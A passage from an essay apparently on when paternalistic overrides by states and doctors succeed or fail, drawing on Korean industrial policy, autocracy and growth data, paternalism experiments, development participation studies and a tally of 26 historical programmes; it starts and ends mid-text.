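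Later that year Warren and colleagues published a study in *Science Advances* that followed Americans who had been in high school in 1980. Those who had grown up with the recommended level of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who had not, and no worse on tests of thinking at about age 60. The researchers inferred people's exposure from where they went to school, so the study is not conclusive, but it makes it less likely that ordinary levels cause large harm.

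I think the case for compulsory fluoridation has weakened, even if the fear that it lowers IQ proves unfounded. An override has to be better than what people would do without it, and what they would do has changed since 1945. The policy may have been justified then and no longer be justified now.

### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

The usual example of a ruler who knew better than his people about the economy is Park Chung-hee, a general who ran South Korea from 1961 to 1979. In January 1973 his government announced a drive to build up steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics, petrochemicals and metals such as aluminium. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) attributes the drive mainly to military motives. The United States had said in 1969 that it would no longer defend its Asian allies directly, and South Korea had no arms industry. The government also promised prosperity, so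 its motives were mixed.

Outside experts thought the plan foolish. The World Bank had helped to block an earlier steel mill, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government went ahead, directing credit to the chosen industries, giving them tax breaks and exempting them from import duties. About half of all domestic lending was subsidised "policy loans", at interest rates about five percentage points below normal.

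Lane compared the industries the government chose with other manufacturing industries, year by year, before and after 1973. Output in the chosen industries grew over 100% more than in the others, relative to its earlier level, and labour productivity was more than 15% higher. The chosen industries also became ten percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets, and companies that bought their products expanded too. The gains lasted after Park died in 1979 and his successors dismantled the programme. Lane found no sign that investment in other industries suffered. Earlier studies were much less favourable.

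These are estimates for industries, so they do not measure how well Koreans lived. They also do not show that the drive needed a dictatorship, though Lane says that Park's seizure of full powers in late 1972 helped make it possible.

Those powers were extensive. Park dissolved the National Assembly under martial law and introduced a constitution that let him stay in office indefinitely and choose a third of its members. Emergency decrees made it a crime to criticise the constitution. In April 1975 the state hanged eight men for a supposed communist plot, less than a day after the Supreme Court upheld their sentences. A court cleared them in 2007. The law also restricted strikes. In August 1979 police stormed the opposition party's headquarters to remove women protesting over the closure of a wig factory. One of the women died. The protests that followed contributed to a split in the regime,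 and Park's intelligence chief shot him dead that October.

Many Koreans have since ranked Park among their best presidents. But in 1987, millions joined the protests that forced the regime to allow a free presidential election. The economy kept growing fast for another decade.

### How often autocrats deliver growth

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China all grew fast under autocrats. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, argues that concluding from such cases that autocrats are good for growth confuses the probability that a fast-growing country is an autocracy with the probability that an autocracy grows fast. He sorted developing countries by average growth per head from 1960 to 2008, counting more than 4% a year as a big success and less than −0.5% as a big failure.

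| Growth per head, 1960–2008 | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Big success | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 70 | 12 |
| Big failure | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 13 |

Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies because most developing countries were autocracies. A country choosing its government needs to know what share of each type succeeded. Nine of the 89 autocracies (10%) became big successes, as did one of the 13 democracies (about 8%).

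The table is weaker evidence that autocracy causes disasters. All ten big failures were autocracies, but Easterly set the cut-off so that there would be as many failures as successes. And if democracies had failed exactly as often as autocracies, about 11% of the time, there would still have been a 21% chance of seeing no failures among 13 of them:

(79 ÷ 89)¹³ ≈ 0.21

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied rulers in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They called an autocrat "growth-positive" if growth during his rule was higher than the overall average by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone should put 2.5% of autocrats in that group, and the actual share was 3.3%, which is not significantly more. Another 6.8% were "growth-negative", far more than chance would produce.

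They also compared growth just before and after these rulers took power. Growth did not improve when the growth-positive autocrats arrived, which suggests that they mostly inherited a boom, but it fell when the growth-negative ones arrived.

It would be a mistake to read this as saying that only 3.3% of autocrats helped their economies. Annual growth jumps about so much that a moderate effect is hard to detect. Suppose growth typically varies by six percentage points from year to year. Over nine years, about the average autocrat's time in office, the uncertainty in his average is

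6 ÷ √9 = 2 points

so he would have to beat the norm by nearly four points a year to count. A ruler who added two points a year, which would be a remarkable achievement, would usually go undetected. The study is better evidence that exceptional autocrats are rare than that ordinary ones make no difference. The same difficulty applies to bad rulers, though, and the researchers still found many more of them than chance predicts.

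Official figures may also make autocrats' economic records look better than they were. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Research by Chan and others, using the same kind of satellite data, found that elected governments also overstated growth and that their popularity tended to rise afterwards. Martinez's data cover 1992 to 2013, so they cannot be used to correct the figures for Park's Korea, though foreign customers could check its exports independently.

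### What the successes share

Seat-belt laws had five advantages over most of the failures in the record. Road deaths are easy to count, and the first results arrived within months. The laws required only one small act. Parliament or voters could repeal them, as voters did in Massachusetts, and opponents were free to say that they did not work. The Great Leap Forward shared only the first advantage, because progress towards its grain target could be counted, but officials falsified the figures.

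Estimating how likely an override with these features is to succeed requires finding the failures that had them as well as the successes. Looking only at the successes would repeat the mistake Easterly describes.

Some overrides succeeded without all of these conditions. Smallpox vaccinators in Bihar could not undo an injection, and villagers had little chance to complain, but the goal was simple and the vaccinators could see from each outbreak whether their method was working. Park jailed his critics and still met his industrial aims. But he could not silence foreign buyers, so exports gave his officials a measure of quality that they could not fake. Early failures in making weapons had already taught them that Korean materials were not good enough. Park reached his target of $10 billion in annual exports in 1977, years ahead of schedule.

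Compulsory schooling is an exception that is harder to judge, because it takes up years of a child's life and its results take decades to appear. Even so, few adults wish they had left school at ten. The size of the benefit is less certain than many people assume. Britain raised the leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and Oreopoulos (2006) estimated that the extra year increased earnings by more than 10%. *Forced to Be Rich?* (Devereux and Hart, 2010) reworked the figures and estimated a gain of 4 to 7% for men, but found none for women.

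Other overrides had all five features and failed. From the 1974 model year, the American government required that most new cars not start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The goal was measurable, and results came quickly. But drivers hated the device, which could stop a car from starting because of a bag of shopping on the passenger seat, and many disconnected it. Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. Few Americans wore belts regularly until states began requiring it a decade later.

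These features may be valuable mainly because they keep failures short. The American starting device irritated drivers for about a year, whereas Soviet peasants remained in collective farms for some sixty years. But they help only if those in charge act on what they learn. Community treatment orders in England have a measurable goal, can be ended at any time and face constant public criticism, yet doctors use them despite the results of the OCTET trial.

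## Experiments and comparisons on choosing for other people

The American seat-belt device and the Soviet collective farm differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why planners misjudge people. Experimenters can change one thing at a time and can often find out what people would have chosen without interference, but they usually study small choices.

### Imposing one's own ideals

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne to decide which options a stranger could choose from. These "choice architects" saw menus such as the one below. The last column shows how often they removed each option.

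| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months | Total | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

Architects could remove any of the stranger's three options as long as they left at least one, and they gained nothing by removing them. They could also write the stranger a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they did not need to remove an option to express an opinion about it. The stranger ranked all three options before learning which were available, so removing one could not spare him any temptation.

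About 38% of the architects never removed an option, and 45% only set a minimum level of patience. In 65% of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said the restriction was better for the stranger, and in about a quarter they said it was worse. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

Economists often justify such limits by pointing to people's weakness for immediate rewards. To test whether the architects had this in mind, the researchers delayed every payment on some menus by a week, so that none was immediate. The architects expected strangers to choose more patiently from these menus, but restricted them at least as much. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. But they were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were impatient and happy.

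An architect who knows little about a stranger can reason from her own case. If she regrets her own impatience, she may try to save him from the same mistake, which would make the least patient architects the strictest. If she thinks he should share her ideals, the most patient would be the strictest. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the architects' own patience online several days earlier, using differently constructed choices so that the architects could not easily copy their answers. The architects who ever removed an option were imposing their own ideals. The most patient of them let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, on menus where the most anyone could take was about €5.

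A patient person may be right that patience is good, so this alone does not prove that the architects were mistaken. But they were also wrong about the facts, because they tended to expect strangers to choose as they would themselves. The least patient architects expected strangers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects did. Patient architects were therefore more likely to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. About 30% of the most patient quarter did so, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people actually chose did not reduce the tendency.

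On average, though, architects overestimated how much the strangers needed their intervention. They guessed that 56% of people would pick the most patient option if free to choose, but 78% of a comparable group did. Ambuehl and colleagues treat this gap with caution, because people tend to spread their guesses too evenly across three options.

Participants showed the same pattern when asked about taxes in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay. Non-smokers supported higher tobacco taxes more than smokers did, and people who seldom binge drank supported higher alcohol taxes more than those who did so often. Relatives who decide for incapacitated patients also draw on their own wishes. Asking what you would want in the other person's place is a common remedy, but it may therefore make the problem worse unless you also imagine having their values.

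### What people on the spot know

An architect who projects her own ideals is filling a gap in her knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, traced the failings of central planning to a similar gap. He accepted that experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought they would still lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which of a farmer's fields floods in spring. Others can benefit from what the farmer knows only if he makes, or helps to make, the decisions that depend on it.

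If Hayek was right, development projects should work better when the people who will use them help to plan them. Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995), in *Does Participation Improve Performance?*, examined 121 rural water projects and concluded that greater participation by the intended users directly caused better results. *The Contribution of People's Participation*, a summary of a report on 121 such projects, gives another possible reason, which is that people who influence a decision have a greater stake in the outcome and will work harder for it. A villager who helped choose the site of a pump may know where the ground stays wet, but she may also care more about repairing the pump.

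Sceptics doubted that participation was the cause. The data were ratings, and an evaluator who saw a working pump might assume that the villagers had been consulted, which is known as a halo effect. Villagers might also have joined in because a project was already going well. Isham and colleagues judged that halo effects did not greatly inflate the results. They also argued that success had not produced the participation, using the timing of projects, case studies and the kind of statistical method that Lowes and Montero used with soil data from Central Africa.

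These answers are reasonable but weaker than random assignment would be, because an agency that consults villagers may also be better at hiring engineers and buying pipes.

Khwaja (2009), in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, came closer to a fair comparison. He studied 132 projects, including irrigation channels, roads and small hydroelectric plants, in 99 communities in the mountains of northern Pakistan. Outside agencies had started the projects, but the communities alone had to maintain them. Engineers inspected each project, and he scored its condition from 0 to 100. A third of the communities had two such projects, so he could compare projects within the same community. Differences in wealth or trust between communities could not explain why a community maintained one project better than the other.

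The benefit of participation depended on the kind of decision. When participation rose by ten percentage points in non-technical decisions, such as what to build and who could use it, maintenance was about 6 points better. When it rose by the same amount in technical decisions, such as the design and scale of the project, maintenance was about 4 points worse. A community that became ten points more involved in both would gain only

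6 − 4 = 2 points

so a researcher who counted all participation together could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

In an earlier article, Khwaja (2004) explained this by noting that people who take part in a decision supply information but also gain influence over it. Their influence does harm when they know less about it than the engineer does. Participation also helped less in unequal communities, perhaps because a few powerful households spoke for everyone else.

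Khwaja calculated that the best-designed project in the worst-performing community would do as well as the worst-designed project in the best-performing one. This suggests that poor design may explain some of the failures that planners often blame on the people. Projects that extended something the community already had were in much better condition than new ones, scoring 42 points higher. The communities were all in a remote, high-altitude region, and nobody assigned levels of participation at random, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

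### Village votes and village meetings

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to two ways of choosing which small public works to propose to a programme funded by a World Bank loan. In 32 villages, representatives chose the proposals at meetings, which about 48 people attended out of an average population of 2,200. Most of those present were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the other 17 villages every adult could vote, and 79% did. Each village chose one general project and one that only women could decide on, and the lists of options were drawn up the same way in both groups.

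The vote made no difference to the type of general project. About 60% were roads or bridges in both sets of villages, so the people at the meetings had chosen much the same types as the voters would have. The vote did put the women's projects in poorer parts of the village more often, but the types of project the women chose by vote were, if anything, closer to what the village leaders preferred.

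Villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the programme and thought the choice fairer, even when the type of project was the same. They also said they were more willing to contribute labour or materials. MIT News reports that they were more likely, by an 18 percent margin, to say that the works would benefit them. But Olken collected his data before anyone decided which proposals to fund, so the villagers were judging a proposal and how their village had reached it. Only about a quarter of the proposals were funded.

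This complicates the later-endorsement test. Approval can rise a lot even when people get the same outcome, so a planner could win approval by letting people vote on a list she drew up to suit herself. But if people value having a say, a village that was never asked is still slightly worse off on the comparison test, even if it gets the road it would have voted for.

Before the choice, Olken had asked villagers which type of project they most wanted. Clean water was the first choice of 23% of women and 3% of men, and a road was the first choice of 38% of women and 61% of men. An engineer could tell them what a well and a road would cost, but their different preferences were not mistakes she could correct.

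### Cash or food

Planners sometimes give people goods instead of cash because they don't trust them to buy what they need. Mexico's food assistance programme gave poor rural households packages of ten foods, such as rice and vegetable oil. In a trial, the government randomly assigned villages to receive food, cash or nothing. Cunha (2014) used the trial in *Testing Paternalism* to examine whether the paternalism was necessary.

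Cunha found that households given cash spent very little of it on alcohol and tobacco and most of it on nutritious food, including fruit and vegetables. There was also little evidence that the food packages led households to eat more overall than cash of equal value did.

The food packages affected what people ate less than it might seem, because families could adjust their other spending. Suppose a family spends 1,000 pesos a month on food and receives a package worth 200. It can buy 200 pesos less food and spend the difference on anything it likes, just as if it had received cash. The package changes the family's diet only if it contains more of some food than the family would have bought, such as ten tins of fish for a family that usually buys two. Some of the ten foods did change diets in this way, and Cunha found small differences in nutrition.

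In practice, the cash was worth 25% less than the food at market prices, according to *The Poverty Impacts of Cash and In-Kind Transfers* (Skoufias, Unar and González-Cossío, 2013). Comparing the two groups without allowing for this would make the food look better than it was.

Other countries show a similar pattern. A post by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes 44 estimates of how cash transfers affect spending on alcohol and tobacco. Spending fell significantly in 12 of them and rose significantly in only 2, and most of the others showed no significant effect. The estimates cover programmes with and without conditions in Latin America, Africa and Asia.

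Averages can hide a few households in which one person did spend the money on alcohol, and food might have been better for those families. But a government that sends food to everyone because of them is treating a rare problem as if it were typical. A better reason to send food may be its effect on prices. Trucking rice into a remote village increases the supply and can lower the price there, while handing out cash increases demand.

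### When the outside expert does better

Khwaja's results suggest that experts do better on questions about means, such as how thick a flood wall must be, but not on questions about ends, such as whether a village should have a flood wall or a road. The choice architects in Cologne were mostly enforcing patience, an end on which they had no special knowledge.

The line between means and ends is sometimes hard to see. Suppose a stranger chooses €4 today and €2 in six months over €15 in six months. If a friend would lend him €4, he could take the €15, repay the loan and have €11 left instead of €2. His choice is then a mistake about means, which anyone good at arithmetic could correct. But if nobody will lend to him and he needs the €4 for a bus to a job interview, he may be right. The architect can do the arithmetic but does not know, as the stranger does, whether he can borrow.

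Hayek's local knowledge is also mostly about means, so experts do not have the advantage on every question about means. Their advantage is greatest where the answer is the same everywhere, as with the strength of concrete or the dose of a vaccine, and disappears where the answer depends on the particular soil, household or season. Tanzanian planners and peasants could agree that schools and clean water were worth having, but the planners still put houses too far from the fields. The overconfidence that Scott called high modernism largely consists of treating questions that depend on local conditions as if they had the same answer everywhere. Experts can also be wrong about questions that do have the same answer everywhere, as the French doctors were about Lomidine.

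Even where experts know better, they seldom need to override anyone. The engineers in northern Pakistan did best when villagers chose the project and delegated its design to them. If a dispute is about facts, the expert can usually explain them, except in an emergency like the one on Mill's bridge or when the person cannot understand. If the person understands and still disagrees, the dispute was probably about what is worth having, or the person knows something the expert does not.

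### From small experiments to large programmes

The architects in Cologne were mostly students, acting alone, with at most €15 at stake. Real planners usually have more experience and work in organisations, where colleagues can correct them. But planners also have careers to protect, and their subordinates may hide bad news, as Chinese officials did during the Great Leap Forward. The experiment removed those pressures, but the architects still imposed their own ideals. Good intentions and a lack of self-interest are therefore not enough to prevent this mistake.

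The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. On average, the limits set by the architects who restricted anything would have affected only about 6% of people, at a cost of a few euros each. There is some evidence of a link with real policies, since architects who were stricter in the laboratory also expressed more support for taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks and for limits on short-term loans. But supporting a policy doesn't show how they would act if they could use force. Ambuehl and colleagues hoped to repeat the research with doctors and policymakers, whose judgments matter more than those of students.

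The studies in Pakistan, Indonesia and Mexico involved real projects and real money, but none tested the use of force. They compared people who had more say with people who had less, and almost all of them could refuse to cooperate. In northern Pakistan, villagers who did not like a project could stop maintaining it, and some projects were damaged within a year of construction. Khwaja measured failure by this neglect, which also limited the harm a bad project could do to the village. Tanzanian families whose old houses soldiers had burned could not abandon a badly sited village so easily, so the same planning mistake could do far more harm.

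## Estimating how often overrides go wrong

Khwaja could compare 132 projects in Pakistan because engineers had inspected them all and he scored them on one scale. Nobody has done the same for overrides. The historical cases allow a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on what we count and on why historians and doctors wrote about those cases.

### Choosing what to count

Programmes are the most useful unit for estimating how often overrides go wrong, because they are what governments and hospitals usually decide to start or stop. Counting individual decisions would let one well-documented programme dominate the estimate, since Allegheny County alone supplied more than 16,000 psychiatric evaluations. Counting whole regimes would combine the Great Leap Forward and the one-child policy into a single case for China.

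She should then set a rule for which programmes to include before she looks at how any of them turned out. As before, those in charge must have claimed at the time to be acting for people's own good. Those people (or their parents) must also have objected or had no real chance to refuse. This rule leaves out Kronstadt, where the party was putting down a revolt, and Stockholm's congestion charge, which protected other people from traffic. It also leaves out Mexico's food packages, which nobody had to accept.

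The best sample would be a complete list, such as every health and safety law that one parliament passed in thirty years. Emanuel and colleagues compiled the equivalent for decisions by including every first evaluation in the county over almost ten years. The 26 programmes below are not a complete list, and most became well known because of how they turned out, so their failure rate needs correcting before use.

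A verdict can also depend on when it is made. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) re-examines the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that Chileans competing for shares of the national income would eventually learn to control inflation. His figures stopped in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. Geddes extended them to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. Similarly, Argentina's reforms looked like a success in 1995 and a disaster in 2002. Each verdict below rests on the latest evidence rather than on how things stood when the programme ended.

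### Twenty-six programmes on three tests

"Unclear" means the evidence is mixed, missing or too disputed to support a verdict. A question mark means researchers or the people involved seriously dispute the verdict. A dagger marks a possible pretext.

| Programme | Class | Own aims | Later endorsement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet collectivisation† | Revolutionary | Failed | Failed | Failed |
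| Thought reform of Western prisoners | Revolutionary | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Great Leap Forward | Revolutionary | Failed | Unclear | Failed |
| One-child policy | Revolutionary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gorbachev's alcohol restrictions | Revolutionary | Unclear | Unclear | Passed? |
| Xinjiang centres† | Revolutionary | Unclear | Unclear | Failed |
| Residential schools† | State | Passed? | Failed | Failed? |
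| High Arctic relocation† | State | Failed? | Failed | Failed |
| Tanzanian villagisation | State | Unclear | Unclear | Failed? |
| Structural adjustment loans | State | Failed? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russian privatisation† | State | Failed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Polish price reform | State | Passed | Unclear | Passed? |
| South Korean heavy industry | State | Passed | Unclear | Passed? |
| Compulsory schooling | State | Passed | Passed | Passed |
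| Seat-belt laws | State | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| American seat-belt starting device | State | Failed | Failed | Failed? |
| Sleeping-sickness campaigns | Medical | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Greenland contraception | Medical | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Indian sterilisation drive | Medical | Unclear | Failed | Failed |
| Lobotomy | Medical | Unclear | Unclear | Failed |
| Withheld cancer diagnoses | Medical | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
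| Community treatment orders | Medical | Failed | Unclear | Failed? |
| Emergency psychiatric holds, judgment-call patients only | Medical | Failed | Unclear | Failed? |
| Forced smallpox vaccination | Medical | Passed | Unclear | Passed |
| School vaccine mandates | Medical | Passed | Unclear | Passed |
| Water fluoridation | Medical | Passed | Unclear | Passed? |

Some of these judgments are close. Community treatment orders fail the comparison test because patients lost months of liberty for no measurable gain, but someone who puts little value on that liberty would rate the orders equal to the alternative.

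The two ends of the range in the last column of the next table are the results if every unclear case passed and if every unclear case failed.

| Test | Passed | Failed | Unclear | Failure rate, clear cases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own aims | 9 | 9 | 8 | 50% | 35–65% |
| Later endorsement | 2 | 7 | 17 | 78% | 27–92% |
| Comparison | 8 | 13 | 5 | 62% | 50–69% |

The overrides were more successful when judged by the targets of those in charge than by the welfare of the people overridden. Officials in Greenland, for example, lowered the birth rate as they intended but harmed women. The endorsement figures are of little use, because in 17 of the 26 cases nobody asked people who were free to answer, or the answers were mixed or shaped by the programme itself.

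Without the five cases that may have been pretexts, the failure rate on the comparison test drops from 13 in 21 (62%) to 9 in 17 (53%). Even if the sample were random, so few cases would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The cases are also not independent, since the same party ran four of the Chinese cases and the same state ran two of the Soviet ones.

### Which group does a case belong to?

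The philosopher Alan Hájek uses his own chance of living to 80 to illustrate a deeper problem. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share who reach 80 differs between these groups. Each share is accurate, but none is simply *his* chance. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek argued that it affects all the main theories of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

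Overrides failed the comparison test in 4 of 5 cases (80%) among revolutionary regimes, 5 of 8 (63%) among medical overrides and 4 of 8 (50%) among state programmes. The order of the last two groups depends on how two cases are classified. The medical group includes the contraception campaign in Greenland and the sterilisation drive in India, but governments ran both, so they could just as well count as state programmes. Moving them would raise the state rate to 6 in 10 (60%) and lower the medical rate to 3 in 6 (50%).

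An official who wants to force something on people can make her plan look safer by classing it as a public health measure, while her opponents can class it as social engineering. A narrower group of past cases would match her plan better but provide less evidence. She should at least choose the group by features anyone could observe before the outcome, such as whether people can leave and whether critics can speak, and report how the failure rate changes when she uses other groups.

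The reference class problem is easier to manage for someone who makes many similar decisions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when a system makes predictions about many people at once, although they cannot solve it for a single case. A county that evaluates thousands of patients can check its predictions against results for many kinds of patient, but a government planning a one-time resettlement cannot check its predictions this way.

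### Famous failures and forgotten ones

Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and found that repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia the more repressive countries did grow faster, but across the developing world slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Many scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow, because South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown fast while controlling their workers. Park Chung-hee's government in South Korea, for example, restricted strikes during the country's boom.

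Geddes accepts that such a simple test cannot prove the theory false. But she argues that the famous cases could never have shown it to be true, because scholars had picked them for the outcome they wanted to explain. East Asia was a biased sample in the same way, because the whole region had grown unusually fast. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even when they don't want to generalise beyond the cases they study.

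Overrides become famous mostly by failing. Historians write books about famines, but few people study the building codes that stop houses from burning down. If failures are more likely than successes to enter the record, there is a simple correction:

true odds of failure = observed odds of failure ÷ how many times likelier failures are to enter the record

Suppose that 16 of 20 famous overrides failed, so the observed odds of failure are 4 to 1. If historians are four times as likely to record a failure as a success, the true odds are 1 to 1, and the failure rate is 50% instead of 80%. For example, there might have been 40 failures, of which historians recorded 16, and 40 successes, of which they recorded 4.

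Nobody knows the right number to divide by. The observed odds in the 26 programmes are 13 failures to 8 successes on the comparison test, and the corrected rate varies widely:

| If failures are… | Corrected odds of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| four times as likely to enter the record | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| twice as likely | 0.8 to 1 | 45% |
| equally likely | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| half as likely | 3.25 to 1 | 76% |

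The last row is possible because some overrides make their own failures hard to see. Stalin suppressed the 1937 census, and residential schools often left dead children unnamed in their records. The Greenland campaign began in 1966 but attracted wide attention only after a Danish podcast in 2022. The more effectively an override silences people or changes what they want, the more likely it is to be remembered as a success.

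Academic journals also favour successes. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, cites an estimate that researchers are over 30 times as likely to publish statistically significant results as insignificant ones. If nine out of ten published studies of some policy reported an effect, the same formula would reduce the odds from 9 to 1 to 0.3 to 1, so only about 23% of all studies, published or not, would have found one.

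The record seems to allow only a rough estimate, that between 30% and 75% of overrides fail. The 30% figure would be too low for anyone planning to silence objectors, because the correction that produces it assumes that failures come to light.

### Knowing how it turned out

People who judge the past know what happened next, and this affects their judgment of what anyone could have foreseen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%.

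He told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. Across several such stories, students thought the result they were told was more likely, whether or not it was true. The average increase was about 11 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Being told a result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more attention to a remark that British officers had learnt caution after early defeats.

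In a second experiment, students who knew the supposed result were asked to answer as if they did not, but they still overestimated its chances by about 9 points. In a third, students overestimated how likely the result had seemed to other students who did not know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. But psychologists have found the same bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and legal disputes, so historians probably have it too.

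Hindsight affects what people learn from a famine, though not how many people died in it. Anyone who knows about the famine finds Peng Dehuai's letter of 1959 an obvious warning, but Mao's officials read it amid reports of record harvests. A reader who thinks that only a fool could have missed the signs may also think that the failure rate does not apply to her own plans. As Fischhoff warned, people who underestimate how surprising the past was have little reason to change the ideas they use to predict the future.

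Documents written before the outcome are the best remedy for hindsight bias. Peter Bryce's 1907 report shows that the Canadian government knew its schools were killing children, so we can condemn what it did next without relying on hindsight. The World Bank's surviving advice against a Korean steel mill shows that well-informed people can be wrong about an override that later succeeds. Where no such documents exist, Fischhoff's result offers a crude correction. Someone who now thinks planners should have seen a 75% chance of failure, or odds of 3 to 1, could halve the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance.

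### Average cases and doubtful ones

A failure rate for a whole programme is an average, and a decision to expand or cut the programme depends on the cases at its edge. Suppose doctors hospitalise 100 people by force, and that 60 of them are plainly in danger while the other 40 are judgment-call cases. If hospital helps 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, it helps

54 + 16 = 70

people, or 70% of everyone hospitalised. A minister might quote the 70% as a reason to commit more people. But the next people whom doctors commit will mostly resemble the 40, and for them the failure rate is 60%.

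These figures are invented, but the real ones for Allegheny County may be similar. Proof that a programme harms people in doubtful cases is a reason to narrow it, but not necessarily to abolish it, because its other overrides may succeed.

The 26 verdicts mix the two kinds of rate. The entry for emergency holds covers only doubtful cases, while the entry for seat-belt laws covers every driver. With better data, an investigator would report both rates for each programme.

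### How often ordinary programmes fail

Most attempts to improve people's lives achieve little, so a 62% failure rate is less bad than it sounds. In *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, Rossi (1987) proposed an Iron Law: the best guess about the effect of any large social programme, before anyone tests it, is zero. His Stainless Steel Law added that the better the test, the more likely it is to find no effect.

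The sociologist Peter Rossi did not base these laws on a count, and *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes them as a humorous overstatement. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that the original paper had embarrassed him and that nobody could take the laws seriously as he had first stated them. Some programmes did work, but he still thought that perhaps most credible evaluations found little or no effect.

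Straight Talk on Evidence, an American foundation's website that reviews trials, reports that close to 90% of 90 educational programmes tested in government-funded randomised trials had weak or no positive effects. The figure for job training and similar schemes was about 75%. Similarly, 80 to 90% of 13,000 trials of new ideas at Google and Microsoft reportedly found no significant effect. Stevenson reviewed more than fifty years of randomised trials in criminal justice and found that most programmes had little lasting effect, and that those that succeeded once usually failed elsewhere.

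The Nurse-Family Partnership, an American scheme in which nurses visit new mothers at home, shows how fragile success can be. The Straight Talk on Evidence team used it as their leading example when persuading the federal government to fund home visits. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* reports that a later evaluation of the scheme's expansion in South Carolina was among several that found little or no effect, even though staff had taken plenty of care to run the programmes well.

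Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* calls Stevenson's pessimistic position "fundamentally flawed" and says that such critics expect a single cause even though human behaviour is complicated. This objection seems to concern what policymakers should conclude from the trials more than how often the programmes failed.

These rates are not directly comparable with the one for overrides. A programme fails a trial if it does no better than the usual services, and few of the 26 overrides were tested that way. Community treatment orders were, and they did no better. If researchers could run such trials on the others, some apparent successes on the own-aims test would probably no longer count as successes.

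The two kinds of failure also have different consequences. Most of the programmes in the trials were small and people could usually turn them down, so the typical failure wasted money and left everyone much as they were. An override that achieves nothing has still taken away people's freedom to choose. Larger overrides also usually changed people's lives, for better or worse, as when Tanzanian soldiers moved families. So the evidence from ordinary programmes should make planners doubt that they can produce the benefits they promise, but it is little help in estimating how much harm they might do.

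### How often people's own choices go wrong

The case for overriding people depends on how badly they choose for themselves, which also varies with the decision. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004) found that about nine in ten smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia said they would not start if they could live their lives again. By contrast, a 2016 review of 59 studies found that patients felt little regret about their medical decisions, averaging about 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. Patients may understate their regret because it is painful to admit, and neither result shows that people wanted someone else to decide for them.

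The economist Steven Levitt invited people struggling with a major decision, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, to let a coin toss decide. Many followed the result, though they were free to ignore it. Six months later, those whose toss came up for making a change were happier than those whose toss came up for staying put. People torn between the two options had apparently been too cautious on average. A wise adviser could have helped them by saying so, without forcing anyone.

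The 62% failure rate for the 26 overrides means that, by the comparison test, the people overridden were right in 62% of the clear cases and wrong in 38%. Someone in authority had judged these choices so mistaken that force was justified. People's everyday choices, which no official thought worth overriding, presumably go wrong less often.

### When an override is worth the risk

A failure rate becomes a guide to action only when combined with what is at stake. Let G be what people gain if an override is right, and L what they lose if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, the override does more good than harm on average when

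*p* × G > (1 − *p*) × L

which rearranges to

*p* > L ÷ (G + L)

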